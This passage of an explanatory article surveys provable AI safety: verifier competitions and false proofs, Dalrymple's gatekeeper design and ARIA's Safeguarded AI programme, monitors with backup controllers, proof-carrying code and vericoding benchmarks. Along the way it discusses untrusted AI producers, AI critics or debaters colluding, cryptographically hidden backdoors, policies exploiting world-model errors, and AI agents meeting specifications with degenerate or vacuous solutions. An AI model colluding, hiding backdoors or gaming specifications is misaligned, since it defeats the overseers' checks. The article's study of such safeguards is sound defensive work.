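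α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Second place went to vibecheck, which a two-person team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. So AI can now help to build competitive verifiers, but a verifier's own code belongs to the trusted base of every proof it produces, whoever wrote it. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network. They have no comparable check for a claimed proof, which stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

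One benchmark tests for false proofs by hiding a counterexample in every task, so any reported proof is probably the result of a bug. In 2025 NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of the 50 properties, and CORA reported proofs for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team had designed the benchmark. The false proofs earned points under one of the two scoring rules that Kaulen and colleagues applied.

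Their long-term goal is to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check. This would apply the output-level approach to the verifier itself. Nobody would need to trust vibecheck's code, or the AI that wrote it, if a small proof checker accepted its results.

Even a perfect verifier may prove a property of a slightly different network from the one in use, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. For their verification competition, Ladner and colleagues now test every counterexample with one fixed version of the software, because an input very close to a boundary can produce different answers on different machines. They acknowledge that this makes the competition reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right.

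### Training networks that are easier to verify

Defenders of agent-level proofs reply that developers need not verify whatever network ordinary training happens to produce. They can train a network so that its properties are easy to prove. One way is to compute interval bounds during training and penalise the network when the bounds allow a wrong answer. Training then favours weights for which cheap bounds are enough. (A more radical option is to extract ordinary code from the network and deploy the code instead.)

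The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on the weights that implement it. For example, a tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network into another that computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove. This suggests that training could plausibly make a network easier to verify with little effect on its behaviour.

The competition results are less clear. The CORA benchmark uses nine versions of one network design, one for each combination of three image datasets and three training methods, two of which aim to make verification easier. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 153 of the 180 tasks, 131 with counterexamples and only 22 with proofs. These totals combine all three methods, so they don't show how much the special training helped. One of the two vision transformers in the earlier table was also trained with a small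 interval penalty. Both transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, although their small size may explain much of that. Developers have not yet shown that they can train a large, highly capable network that is also easy to verify.

Training a network to be verifiable helps against sabotage. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. If the cryptography holds, no efficient and sound verifier can certify every honest network of the same kind as free of backdoors, because such a verifier would expose the sabotaged networks by rejecting them. But a developer doesn't need to certify every honest network. She can reject any network she can't certify, including many harmless ones, and keep training until one passes.

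### Shorter proofs through understanding

The tools in the competition treat a network as a mass of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, offers another way to shorten proofs. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, aiming to prove a minimum accuracy for small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. These networks have a single attention layer and none of the other processing layers found in a language model.

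The most obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. A network that takes four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running them all gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number multiplies the count by 64. Suppose a researcher finds that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof based on this explanation can compare how much attention the network gives to each number in a pair, and there are only 4,096 pairs, however many numbers the input contains. The proof must then bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. This makes the result less tight, so the proof may guarantee an accuracy well below the real one.

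Gross and colleagues tried proofs that used varying amounts of understanding of the network and found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. They could also judge an explanation by the bound it produced, since more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. However, they could not much shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, then returns a worst-case bound. The explanation works like a certificate and can come from an unreliable source, including another AI, because a wrong explanation should weaken the bound but not make it false. The paper cites later uses of the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

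The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Any explanation leaves small effects that follow no pattern, and a proof has to assume that they all push in the worst direction. Suppose there are 100 such effects, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and the right answer leads the next-best answer by 3 points. In the worst case the effects add up to 10, so the proof fails. If they are independent and evenly spread, their sum is typically about 0.6, and the right answer is almost certain to stay ahead. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with guarantees about typical cases.

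The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment theory, has argued for such estimates in general. Its researchers want to build a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them, then revises its guess. A proof never needs revising, but many true statements about a large network may have no proof short enough to find. The researchers hope that an estimate based on the network's structure could also detect failures too rare to appear in tests.

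The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the effects are independent. In the example above, an estimator would put the combined effect at about 0.6. But if training or an attacker had caused all 100 effects to align on one unusual input, the true combined effect on that input would be 10 and the network would answer wrongly. Someone who knew about the connection could correct the estimate, but safety researchers worry most about connections that nobody has noticed. A heuristic estimate therefore can't replace a sound bound where an adversary may have influenced the network. It may still be better than random testing, which can miss the same input.

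### Bounds on language-model outputs

One can prove some properties of a language model without analysing its weights. BEAVER (Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that computes bounds on the probability that a model's output meets a constraint. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, describe these bounds as sound and give correct formatting, the absence of leaked personal data and code without vulnerabilities as examples of constraints. The constraint must be prefix-closed, which means that if a text meets it, every beginning of that text does too. A ban on leaking personal data fits this definition because once an answer contains someone's phone number, no continuation can undo the leak.

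This makes it possible to calculate exact bounds on the probability that an answer is clean, meaning free of personal data. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Suppose that, for a certain prompt, a search has found complete clean answers with a combined probability of 0.6, and beginnings that already contain personal data with a combined probability of 0.1. The remaining 0.3 is unexplored, so the probability of a clean answer lies between 0.6 and 0.9. If further search shows that 0.2 of this 0.3 is clean and 0.05 is not, the bounds tighten to 0.8 and 0.85.

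The calculation avoids the problem of scale because it uses only the model's output probabilities. But it covers only the prompts that someone has specified, and a new prompt can lead to different behaviour. A program must also be able to test the constraint. The user can run that program on each answer before relying on it, which shows whether that particular answer meets the constraint, while a probability of 0.85 leaves this uncertain. The bound is more useful before there are answers to check, for example when choosing between models.

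Moon and Varshney go further and argue that no method that acts on the AI itself can give a guarantee that covers every case, because all such methods depend on properties of learned behaviour that nobody can verify. They verify the software around the AI instead. Their claim is too strong in general, because the ACAS Xu proofs cover every input in a stated region and depend only on the network's weights and the correctness of the verifier. But nothing in the competition results contradicts their claim for the language models that control today's agents.

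### What a network's formula leaves out

Even if faster verifiers and better training eventually overcome the problem of scale, a separate obstacle will remain, because a network's formula covers only its inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues proved statements about the formula, like "the network advises a strong right turn." They left it to future work to show that following the advisories prevents collisions, which also depends on how fast the aircraft turns, what the other aircraft does and whether the sensors are right.

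Engineers can sometimes extend the formula to describe the missing part of the world. In one competition benchmark, a network predicts how to operate a power grid. The designers attached equations that calculate how far each prediction violates physical limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line. In 2025 the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 58 of the benchmark's 69 properties and refuted 5. The designers acknowledge that the changes in demand they consider do not exactly match physical laws. Researchers who verify neural controllers similarly include a model of the machine the network controls.

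Cameras are harder to model because no short set of equations describes every image a camera might record. Another benchmark therefore uses a trained network as the world model. This network generates images of a car at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. A proof about the two networks together covers only images that the first network can generate, but a real camera may record fog or a type of vehicle that was absent from the training images.

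In language tasks, a provable property can be far from the intended one. In the competition's text benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the result. One task is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. To write a specification, the designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained them all. The property to be proved is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases in 2025, proving 433 and refuting 647. But a counterexample may correspond to no actual sentence, and a proof does not cover paraphrases outside the box. The language model that produces the numbers is also unverified.

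The competition's new standard specification language, introduced in 2026, can express properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one, which the old standard could not. But it does not define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a rule such as "never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed" would need formal definitions of harm and causation, neither of which is easy to formalise in general. They also require the world model to cover all of the system's potential future effects that matter for safety. For a network that predicts power flows, a known set of equations covers most of these effects. Verifying a general-purpose agent that can write software, send messages and spend money would require a model of almost everything those actions could affect.

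## An untrusted AI proposes a control policy with a certificate

Nobody can model everything a general-purpose agent might affect, but people can model a single power grid or supply chain much better. David Dalrymple's gatekeeper design takes advantage of this by having a powerful AI produce a controller for just one such system, rather than run the system itself. The AI also produces evidence that the controller is safe, and a small program checks that evidence before anyone switches the controller on.

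### From open agencies to a gatekeeper

The design grew out of Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which compares two ways of using very capable AI. In the familiar one, a single agent has a goal, makes its own plans and acts on them, and people may never see the plans. In what Drexler calls an open agency, people give the goal to several generative models, which propose many different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and specialised agents carry out the chosen one in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. One system has to pass its plan to another, so the plan can't stay hidden inside a network. Drexler separates the roles, but the same very capable model could fill any of them.

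He intends this for long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, and leaves fast tasks like driving to single agents. His scheme also relies on the critics' judgement. If the critics are AIs as unreliable as the planners, they may miss a harmful plan or collude with the planner that proposed it.

Dalrymple posted his own version, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, on LessWrong in December 2022 under the name davidad. The forum's index entry, *Open Agency Architecture*, credits the proposal to both men. Dalrymple separates three activities: learning a model of the world and what people want from it, planning against that model, and acting in real time. He also replaces the critics' judgement with a proof where he can. AIs still help to find the proof, for instance by guessing which cases the verifier should split first. A bad guess wastes computing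 time but cannot make the verifier accept a false result, so Dalrymple thinks these AIs would have little opportunity to collude this way. He is less confident about debates between two AIs, which he expects to end in collusion once the debaters are capable enough.

The plan rested on several hypotheses. Researchers would have to train a scientific model that was accurate enough and that people fully understood. A readable list of conditions would have to rule out the worst outcomes, and verifying trained policies would have to become practical soon enough. Dalrymple expected that if any of these hypotheses failed, people would notice before deployment, and the project would flop without causing a catastrophe. This is plausible for verification, because a verifier that runs out of time returns no proof. It is less plausible for the model and the list of conditions, because a proof can succeed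 even when either omits something important.

Dalrymple now describes that draft as largely outdated. Its successor is the programme he designed for ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research for the British government. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, describes a workflow with these steps:

1. People and AI systems write a world model together. The AI extracts data from spreadsheets, drawings and scientific papers and suggests equations. Teams of people audit the result, because the proof will treat it as the truth about what can happen.
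2. They write the specification in terms of the same model. It might limit the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. An AI training process turns a large general-purpose model into a policy for this one task. It may shrink the network or retrain it to make it easier to verify.
4. Another AI searches for a certificate that the policy meets the specification in the world model.
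5. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate. If the search turns up a case where the policy fails, the case goes back into training.
6. After deployment, a monitor compares incoming data with the model. A slower but safer backup policy can take over.

The AIs in steps 3 and 4 are untrusted producers, and the artifact is the policy with its certificate. The guarantee is therefore output-level, although the output is a neural network that will control a machine. The obstacles to verifying networks still apply, but they are milder because a controller for one task can be far smaller than the general-purpose model it came from. Someone also has to make sure that the running program computes exactly the function in the proof, and Dalrymple lists a tool for this only as a stretch goal.

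He also accepts evidence weaker than a proof. Since nobody knows whether AIs can find full proofs for complicated systems, a certificate may be the record of a randomised calculation whose answer becomes correct if it runs long enough. The checker then confirms that the calculation followed the rules and used random numbers from a public source, so that the producer could not pick favourable ones. But an estimate from a finite run may be wrong, so passing this check does not guarantee a correct answer as a proof would.

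A working gatekeeper would enforce any specification, including a bad one. Dalrymple acknowledges that the training methods would make accidents rarer but would also make misuse easier. He therefore wanted a secure laboratory to develop the methods, and social scientists to work out how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks.

### A certificate for a draining tank

Suppose a controller drains a tank while an irregular inflow refills it. The level is a whole number from 0 to 10. In the world model, the level under this controller rises by one each minute with probability 1/3 and falls by one with probability 2/3. The tank overflows at level 10, and the run ends at level 0. The tank starts at level 3, and the specification allows an overflow probability of at most 1%.

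The AI delivers the controller with a certificate, the function V(s) = 2^(s − 10), which assigns a number to each level s. The checker has to confirm that V is never negative, that it equals 1 at level 10, and that from every level between 1 and 9 its average value one minute later is no higher than its value now. A rise doubles V and a fall halves it, so the average after one minute is

1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V/2 = V.

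V therefore doesn't grow on average. At level 3 it equals 2⁻⁷, or 1/128, so its average is at most 1/128 after any number of minutes. Each run that has overflowed contributes 1 to this average, and no run contributes less than 0. The probability of an overflow is therefore at most 1/128, or about 0.8%, which meets the specification.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose average never grows. Using one means the check takes little computation, because the checker looks only one minute ahead from each of nine levels. The result still covers runs of any length.

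This example is simple enough that we can calculate the exact risk and compare it with the bound. Every run eventually ends, either at level 10, where V is 1, or at level 0, where V is 1/1024. If P is the probability of an overflow, then P + (1 − P)/1024 = 1/128, so P = 7/1023, or about 0.7%.

The user doesn't need to trust the AI that proposed V. The table shows what happens if it proposes something else.

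| Proposed certificate | Claimed limit on the risk from level 3 | Valid if the chance of rising is at most | Result when the model's chance is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3^(s − 10) | 0.05% | 1/4 | Rejected |
| 2^(s − 10) | 0.8% | 1/3 | Accepted |
| 1.5^(s − 10) | 5.9% | 2/5 | Accepted |
| s/10 | 30% | 1/2 | Accepted |

The claim in the first row is false, since the exact risk is about 0.7%. The checker rejects it because that row's V grows by 2/9 on average each minute. The last two certificates are valid, but their limits are too high for the 1% specification. A careless or dishonest producer can therefore waste the user's time, but it cannot get an unsafe controller accepted if the world model is right. The third column matters when the world model is wrong.

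### Certificates that a network learns

Nobody is likely to guess a formula like 2^(s − 10) for a neural network that steers a real machine, so an AI can train a second network to serve as V instead. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that replaced Dalrymple's in May 2026, Nora Ammann recommends these neural certificates where a direct proof may be intractable, such as a proof that a neural controller keeps a power grid stable. The idea extends the Lyapunov function, which engineers have long used to prove that a system settles down. For example, because friction steadily reduces a swinging pendulum's energy, engineers can prove, without calculating its path, that the pendulum will come to rest.

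Training starts with a sample of states. The training program penalises the second network wherever V is too low in an unsafe state, is too high in a starting state, or grows on average after one step. It can adjust the controller at the same time to make its behaviour easier to certify. A verifier then looks for violations across the whole range of states. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and repeats the process. Training succeeds only when the verifier has proved that no violations remain.

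In the tank example, an AI might begin with V(s) = 3^(s − 10). The verifier would report that V grows from level 9, and the AI would try smaller bases until it reached 2. The loop is the same for a neural certificate, which has thousands of adjustable numbers instead of a single base.

When states are continuous, the verifier can't check every one, but it can test a finite set and bound how much the result varies between them. Suppose the tank's level can be any number from 0 to 10, and the verifier has shown that the average one-minute change in V varies by at most 0.02 per unit of level. If it tests levels 0.1 apart, every level is within 0.05 of a tested one, so the average change in V at the two levels differs by at most 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. If V falls by at least 0.001 on average at each of the 101 tested levels, it doesn't grow on average at any level in between.

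A machine with five such quantities would need 101⁵ test points at the same spacing, or about 10.5 billion. Verifiers can reduce this number by testing coarsely where V falls quickly and finely only where the margin is small. Engineers can also divide a task into stages and certify each one. If five stages each succeed with probability at least 99%, from every state in which the previous stage can end, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%. But the computation needed for the check still rises steeply with the number of quantities that interact. An AI that is very good at finding certificates doesn't change this, although it may find ones that are easier to check.

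### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Suppose the inflow to the tank is heavier than the engineers believed, and the true chance of a rise is 0.4 instead of 1/3. The checker still accepts 2^(s − 10) because it uses the model's figure, and neither it nor the AI has made a mistake. But V actually grows by 10% a minute on average, and the risk of an overflow is about 4.2%, more than five times the certified limit.

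Critics of provable safety object that this is the normal situation. A proof is about symbols, which describe the physical world only approximately. For the dangers that worry people most, the description would also have to include human bodies and minds. A safety proof for the DNA synthesiser, for example, would have to cover the effect of every possible sequence on a person. In 2022 a team at the University of Illinois simulated an unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the body's or city's current state.

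A buyer would also have to know that the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. Ammann treats this as an open problem and says that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it describes the system they are using.

Dalrymple once made the same general objection to Stuart Russell's work. In the draft he wrote as davidad, he says he now thinks people can plausibly make "good enough maps" of the world. His main reason is that a model can leave some probabilities unspecified, as with the person in the warehouse aisle. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

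For the tank, engineers might specify only that the chance of a rise is between 1/3 and 0.4 and may change from minute to minute. The checker would then reject 2^(s − 10) and accept 1.5^(s − 10), which guarantees a risk of at most 5.9% even if the true chance is always 0.4. That bound exceeds the specified 1%, so the AI has to find a better controller, although the present one would be safe enough if the true chance were 1/3.

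Wider ranges weaken the guarantee. If the engineers allow a chance of 0.6, this controller could overflow the tank in 72% of runs, so no certificate could guarantee a lower rate. No controller could be certified against a model that allowed for everything, so the engineers have to set a limit, and the proof cannot show that they set it high enough.

An AI that searches for policies makes errors in the model more dangerous, because it may find and exploit them. Suppose the tank model leaves out the fact that rapid valve movements can burst a pipe. A policy that flicks the valve open and shut may look excellent in the model, and a thorough search is more likely to find it than a casual one, even if the AI intends no harm. A commenter on davidad's draft noted that whatever finds the policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. The hope is that a broad enough set of models will include at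 least one in which the trick fails, so that the policy fails the worst-case check. The commenter observed that much of the plan depends on sets of models broad enough to expose such tricks but narrow enough to let useful policies through, and asked for a small example in which this works.

Defenders also reply that every safety argument makes assumptions about the world. A developer who releases an AI after testing it on 10,000 questions assumes that users will ask similar ones, and Dalrymple points out that users may also use it in more complicated ways. A world model at least puts the assumptions in writing, where experts can dispute them. This is an advantage, but the assumptions can still be false, and a figure such as 0.8% can give people more confidence than the model justifies.

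Another response is to prove something narrower. A DNA synthesiser could reject any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a biosafety committee. Engineers could try to prove that the machine's software and electronics enforce this rule, without modelling cells. People would still have to decide which sequences are safe, and the proof would only ensure that the machine follows their decision.

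Dalrymple concedes part of the objection through his choice of applications. For early demonstrations he wanted areas where scientists already agree on the main mechanisms, where people can take the necessary measurements, and where small differences in starting conditions don't make predictions unreliable. His examples include electricity grids, supply chains and mobile phone networks. The objection is much weaker in these areas than for new viruses or political persuasion, where a gatekeeper would have no adequate model. The design protects against those dangers mainly if people confine powerful AI to tasks they can model.

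### What a monitor and a backup add

If the model may be wrong, operators can watch for signs of error while the controller is running. Some errors show up at once. For example, a monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the tank rises by two levels in a minute, which the model rules out.

Wrong probabilities are harder to notice. A simple statistical test needs about 560 minutes of data to tell a chance of 0.4 from one of 1/3 with a 5% risk of error either way. When the chance is 0.4, a run lasts about 13 minutes on average, so the test takes about 43 runs. If each run has a 4.2% risk of overflow, the tank has a more than 80% chance of overflowing at least once during the test. A monitor that only compares the data with the model may therefore detect the error too late.

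A backup controller protects the tank without having to identify the error first. Suppose the tank has an emergency drain that takes one minute to open and then lowers the level by one every minute. The monitor triggers it whenever the level reaches 8. The level can rise to at most 9 while the drain is opening, and then it only falls. The tank cannot overflow, whatever the chance of a rise, as long as the level never rises by more than one a minute and the sensor and drain both work.

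With this arrangement, an error in the model is less harmful. If the chance of a rise is 0.4 instead of 1/3, the emergency drain opens in 9.6% of runs instead of 2.7%. That may waste water, but it doesn't cause an overflow. The AI's controller no longer needs its own safety proof, because the guarantee now depends on the monitor and the drain, which are much simpler. Ammann describes systems like this, in which one certificate covers a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller together.

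Dalrymple also suggests that when a proof for every possible situation would take too long, a fast verifier could check only the current situation during operation. If it could not verify the main policy's next move in time, the backup would take over.

This depends on a safe state that the system can still reach. An emergency drain works because an empty tank is harmless. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, and cutting off power to a hospital may be as dangerous as the fault that triggered the backup. The monitor must also switch to the backup early enough. If it waited until level 9, the tank could overflow while the drain was opening. So engineers still need a world model for the backup, but it can be cruder than one that predicts how well the main controller will perform.

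### How ARIA's programme changed

The first thesis had a political aim as well as a technical one. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to use the most capable AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In his simplified model of their choices, agreeing to this becomes rational if the safe route takes less than about 15 years and yields more than about 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He estimated that the safe route was then perceived to take 30 years and yield 3%, and he hoped the programme would change those perceptions to 13 years and 6%.

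To get there, he planned to fund a single large laboratory to train AIs for the gatekeeper workflow. In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, ARIA stopped choosing a team for it. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the laboratory was meant to develop would soon arrive without it, and that ARIA would probably have chosen no team anyway. The programme would instead build better tools for any capable AI to use, including languages for writing models and specifications and software for checking proofs.

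The change follows from the design. If a proof checker protects the user from an untrusted producer, it matters little who trained the producer, and a better general-purpose AI can replace a specialised one without any change to the checker. People must still get the specifications and the assumptions around them right. Ammann notes that trust in the system depends more on these as AIs take over more of the proof search, so the programme also funds ways for people to write and audit them. She adds that how much AI helps people still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

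ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. That hypothesis mattered to the original plan because a gatekeeper restrains an AI only if its operator chooses to use one. Once anyone can download a capable model, other people's computers and power stations also need protection from it. Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Ammann, who had worked on it since before its launch, became its director.

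According to her May 2026 thesis, £18 million intended for machine learning went to the tools instead. ARIA puts the total budget at £59 million. Ammann thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AIs produce verified artifacts, such as software, chip designs and control systems, that people can use whether or not the world agrees to restrain AI. Certified controllers for physical systems remain part of the plan, but they come after software.

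This also makes the modelling problem easier. People designed the machine a program runs on and wrote down its rules, so its world model can be far more exact than a model of a river or a crowd. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these systems now use the internet for connections that once ran on dedicated wires. The programme's next funding call, open until 1 July 2026, invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to run adversarial evaluations.

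## Code written by an AI and checked against a specification

ARIA's move towards verified software revives an idea from the 1990s. George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to let people safely run programs from strangers. In their scheme, proof-carrying code, the user publishes a safety policy, and the producer ships each program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The user needs only a small checker to verify the proof and doesn't have to know anything about the producer.

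Suppose the policy forbids reading beyond the end of a list. The list has n items, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and a stranger's program reads item i, where i is a whole number and i ≥ 0. The user's computer goes through the program and derives a *verification condition*, a formula that must be true for the program to be safe. If the program first tests whether i < n, the condition is "if i ≥ 0 and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n", which takes one line to prove. If the program skips the test, the condition is "if i ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ i < n", which has no proof because it is false when i = n.

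Someone might tamper with the program on its way to the user, but her computer derives the condition from the program that arrives. The checker accepts the original proof only if it proves that condition, so any altered program that passes still obeys the policy.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes using cryptographic proofs to check that an AI agent's actions follow a rule. The method turns the rule into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose an agent may pay an invoice for 500 only if the payment p is exactly 500 and the approver's code a is 1 or 2. The rule becomes (p − 500)² + (a − 1)²(a − 2)² = 0. A payment of 510 with approver code 1 gives 100, so it breaks the rule. A short cryptographic proof lets the user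 verify that the result is 0 without seeing p or a. Gabbay adds that the proof doesn't show that the rule is the right one.

### Deploying code instead of the network

Early proof-carrying code dealt with simple properties such as type safety, which, for example, prevents a program from treating text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that AI can extend the method much further by finding proofs too complex for people to create. In their plan, a powerful neural network discovers algorithms, writes them as ordinary code and helps prove the code correct, but the network itself is never deployed. People control the specification, with AI assistance, and no AI may write the proof checker. Powerful hardware would run only programs with a valid proof.

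Tegmark and Omohundro would drop the neural network because its main advantage lies in learning. A small change to one of its parameters usually changes its output only a little, so training can improve it step by step. Ordinary code is much harder to improve this way, since changing a single character can break it. Once training has found a good algorithm, this advantage no longer matters, and they expect ordinary code to run the algorithm just as efficiently.

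They also argue that provable safety is the only reliable kind. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a sufficiently capable AI may find out how. This is right in principle, but a proof can be far too long to find or check, like a case-by-case proof for one of the aircraft networks. Failing to find a proof is therefore only weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

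In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks and built software that translates what a network has learned into Python. The software solved 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve.

Short programs can do these tasks, but nobody knows whether one could translate a novel or hold a conversation. A language model written out as billions of additions and multiplications would be the same network in another notation, and no easier to verify. Nobody could prove even a readable translation program correct, because nobody has a specification of what makes a translation good. A user could still prove narrower properties, such as that the program never opens a network connection.

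Language models that write code directly have progressed much further, and most recent research on AI and verified software studies them.

### What a specification leaves open

Suppose a user asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and her specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. She can add requirements, but some of them still leave other gaps.

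| Specification | A program that meets it | Output for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Return an empty list | Empty list |
| Ascending order, same length as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ascending order, same length, only numbers from the input | Repeat the first number | 3, 3, 3 |
| Ascending order, a rearrangement of the input | Try every order until one is ascending | 1, 2, 3 |

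The last specification determines the output completely, because a list of numbers has only one ascending rearrangement. But it sets no limit on running time. A program that tries every order until it finds the ascending one would meet the specification. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so at a billion orders a second the program could need 77 years. Merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 69 comparisons. *P³* (2026) reports that on two benchmarks without running-time requirements, AI agents sometimes met the formal specification with exponential-time algorithms.

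The specification also covers only the relation between input and output. A program that sorts the list correctly but also sends a copy to a stranger still meets it. The user could forbid all network access, but an observer might still learn something about the list from how long the program takes. The user has to think of each such requirement and state it before anyone can prove that the program meets it.

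### How well AIs write verified code

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) coined the term *vericoding* for having an AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. They tested nine language models in Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass verification conditions to an automatic solver, and the AI adds hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, the AI has to direct the proof itself, step by step. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

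| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

A user can achieve the rates in the last column by running all nine models, because the verifier identifies any attempt that succeeds. Without a verifier, she would have no certain way to tell which of the nine programs was right. However, the tasks are small, typically needing fewer than 100 lines of code.

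AIs improved quickly in 2026. On DafnyBench, where an AI adds proof hints to existing programs, the best result was 68% in June 2024 and 89% for a single model in 2025. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) raised it to 92.7% with an AI agent that repairs its work after each failure. In Lean, the nine models of 2025 together solved 25.4% of VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports an increase from 15% to 55% on VERINA at small computing budgets.

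Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues then settled all 189 VERINA tasks in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). Their system, EasyProver, uses Claude Fable 5 without further training. An agent can hand parts of a proof to other agents, which work separately and return only their results. The hardest proofs used more than 300 of these agents. But EasyProver had an easier job than the models of 2025, because it received a fixed statement, could change only the proof, and could also settle a task by proving the statement false.

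Because such benchmarks had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one, AEGIS, from Rust programs. They translated the programs into Lean, keeping details that mathematical versions leave out. For example, (a + b)/2 is always the average of a and b in mathematics, but a program that stores whole numbers in 32 bits cannot hold a value above about 4.3 billion, so the sum of 3 billion and 3 billion does not fit. The prover must show that the sum never exceeds this limit. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements. Some statements in AEGIS are false by design, so even a perfect prover would not reach 100%.

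In two other benchmarks, the AI is given an English description and writes both the specification and the code. In CLEVER, it must prove that its specification is equivalent to one written by people. The best system in the original 2025 evaluation completed 1 of 161 tasks. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports up to 59. VeriContest requires programs in Rust and tests the AI's specification on examples of right and wrong outputs.

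| Benchmark | Language | Tasks | What the AI supplies | Best 2026 result described here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Dafny | 782 | Hints for existing programs | 92.7% |
| VERINA | Lean | 189 | Proof or refutation of a fixed statement | 100% |
| AEGIS | Lean, translated from Rust | 2,000 | Proof of a fixed statement | 52.7% |
| CLEVER | Lean | 161 | Specification, program and proofs | 37% |
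| VeriContest, LeetCode part | Rust | 687 | Specification, program and proof | 7.8% |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so the table alone doesn't show why the last two rates are low. Closer studies of both benchmarks suggest that specifications are a large part of the reason.

### Proofs of too little

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined what Dafny proves about the programs it accepts. They reran an earlier Dafny method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and generated ten programs for each task. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no postcondition, which is a statement about what the output must be. For these, Dafny had proved only more basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops. Only 1.9% referred to a condition defined in a separate specification.

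Many of the programs were still good, and 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report results more than they blame the method, whose example prompt contains no postcondition. They also acknowledge that their check is crude, because a program can state a meaningful postcondition without referring to a separate specification.

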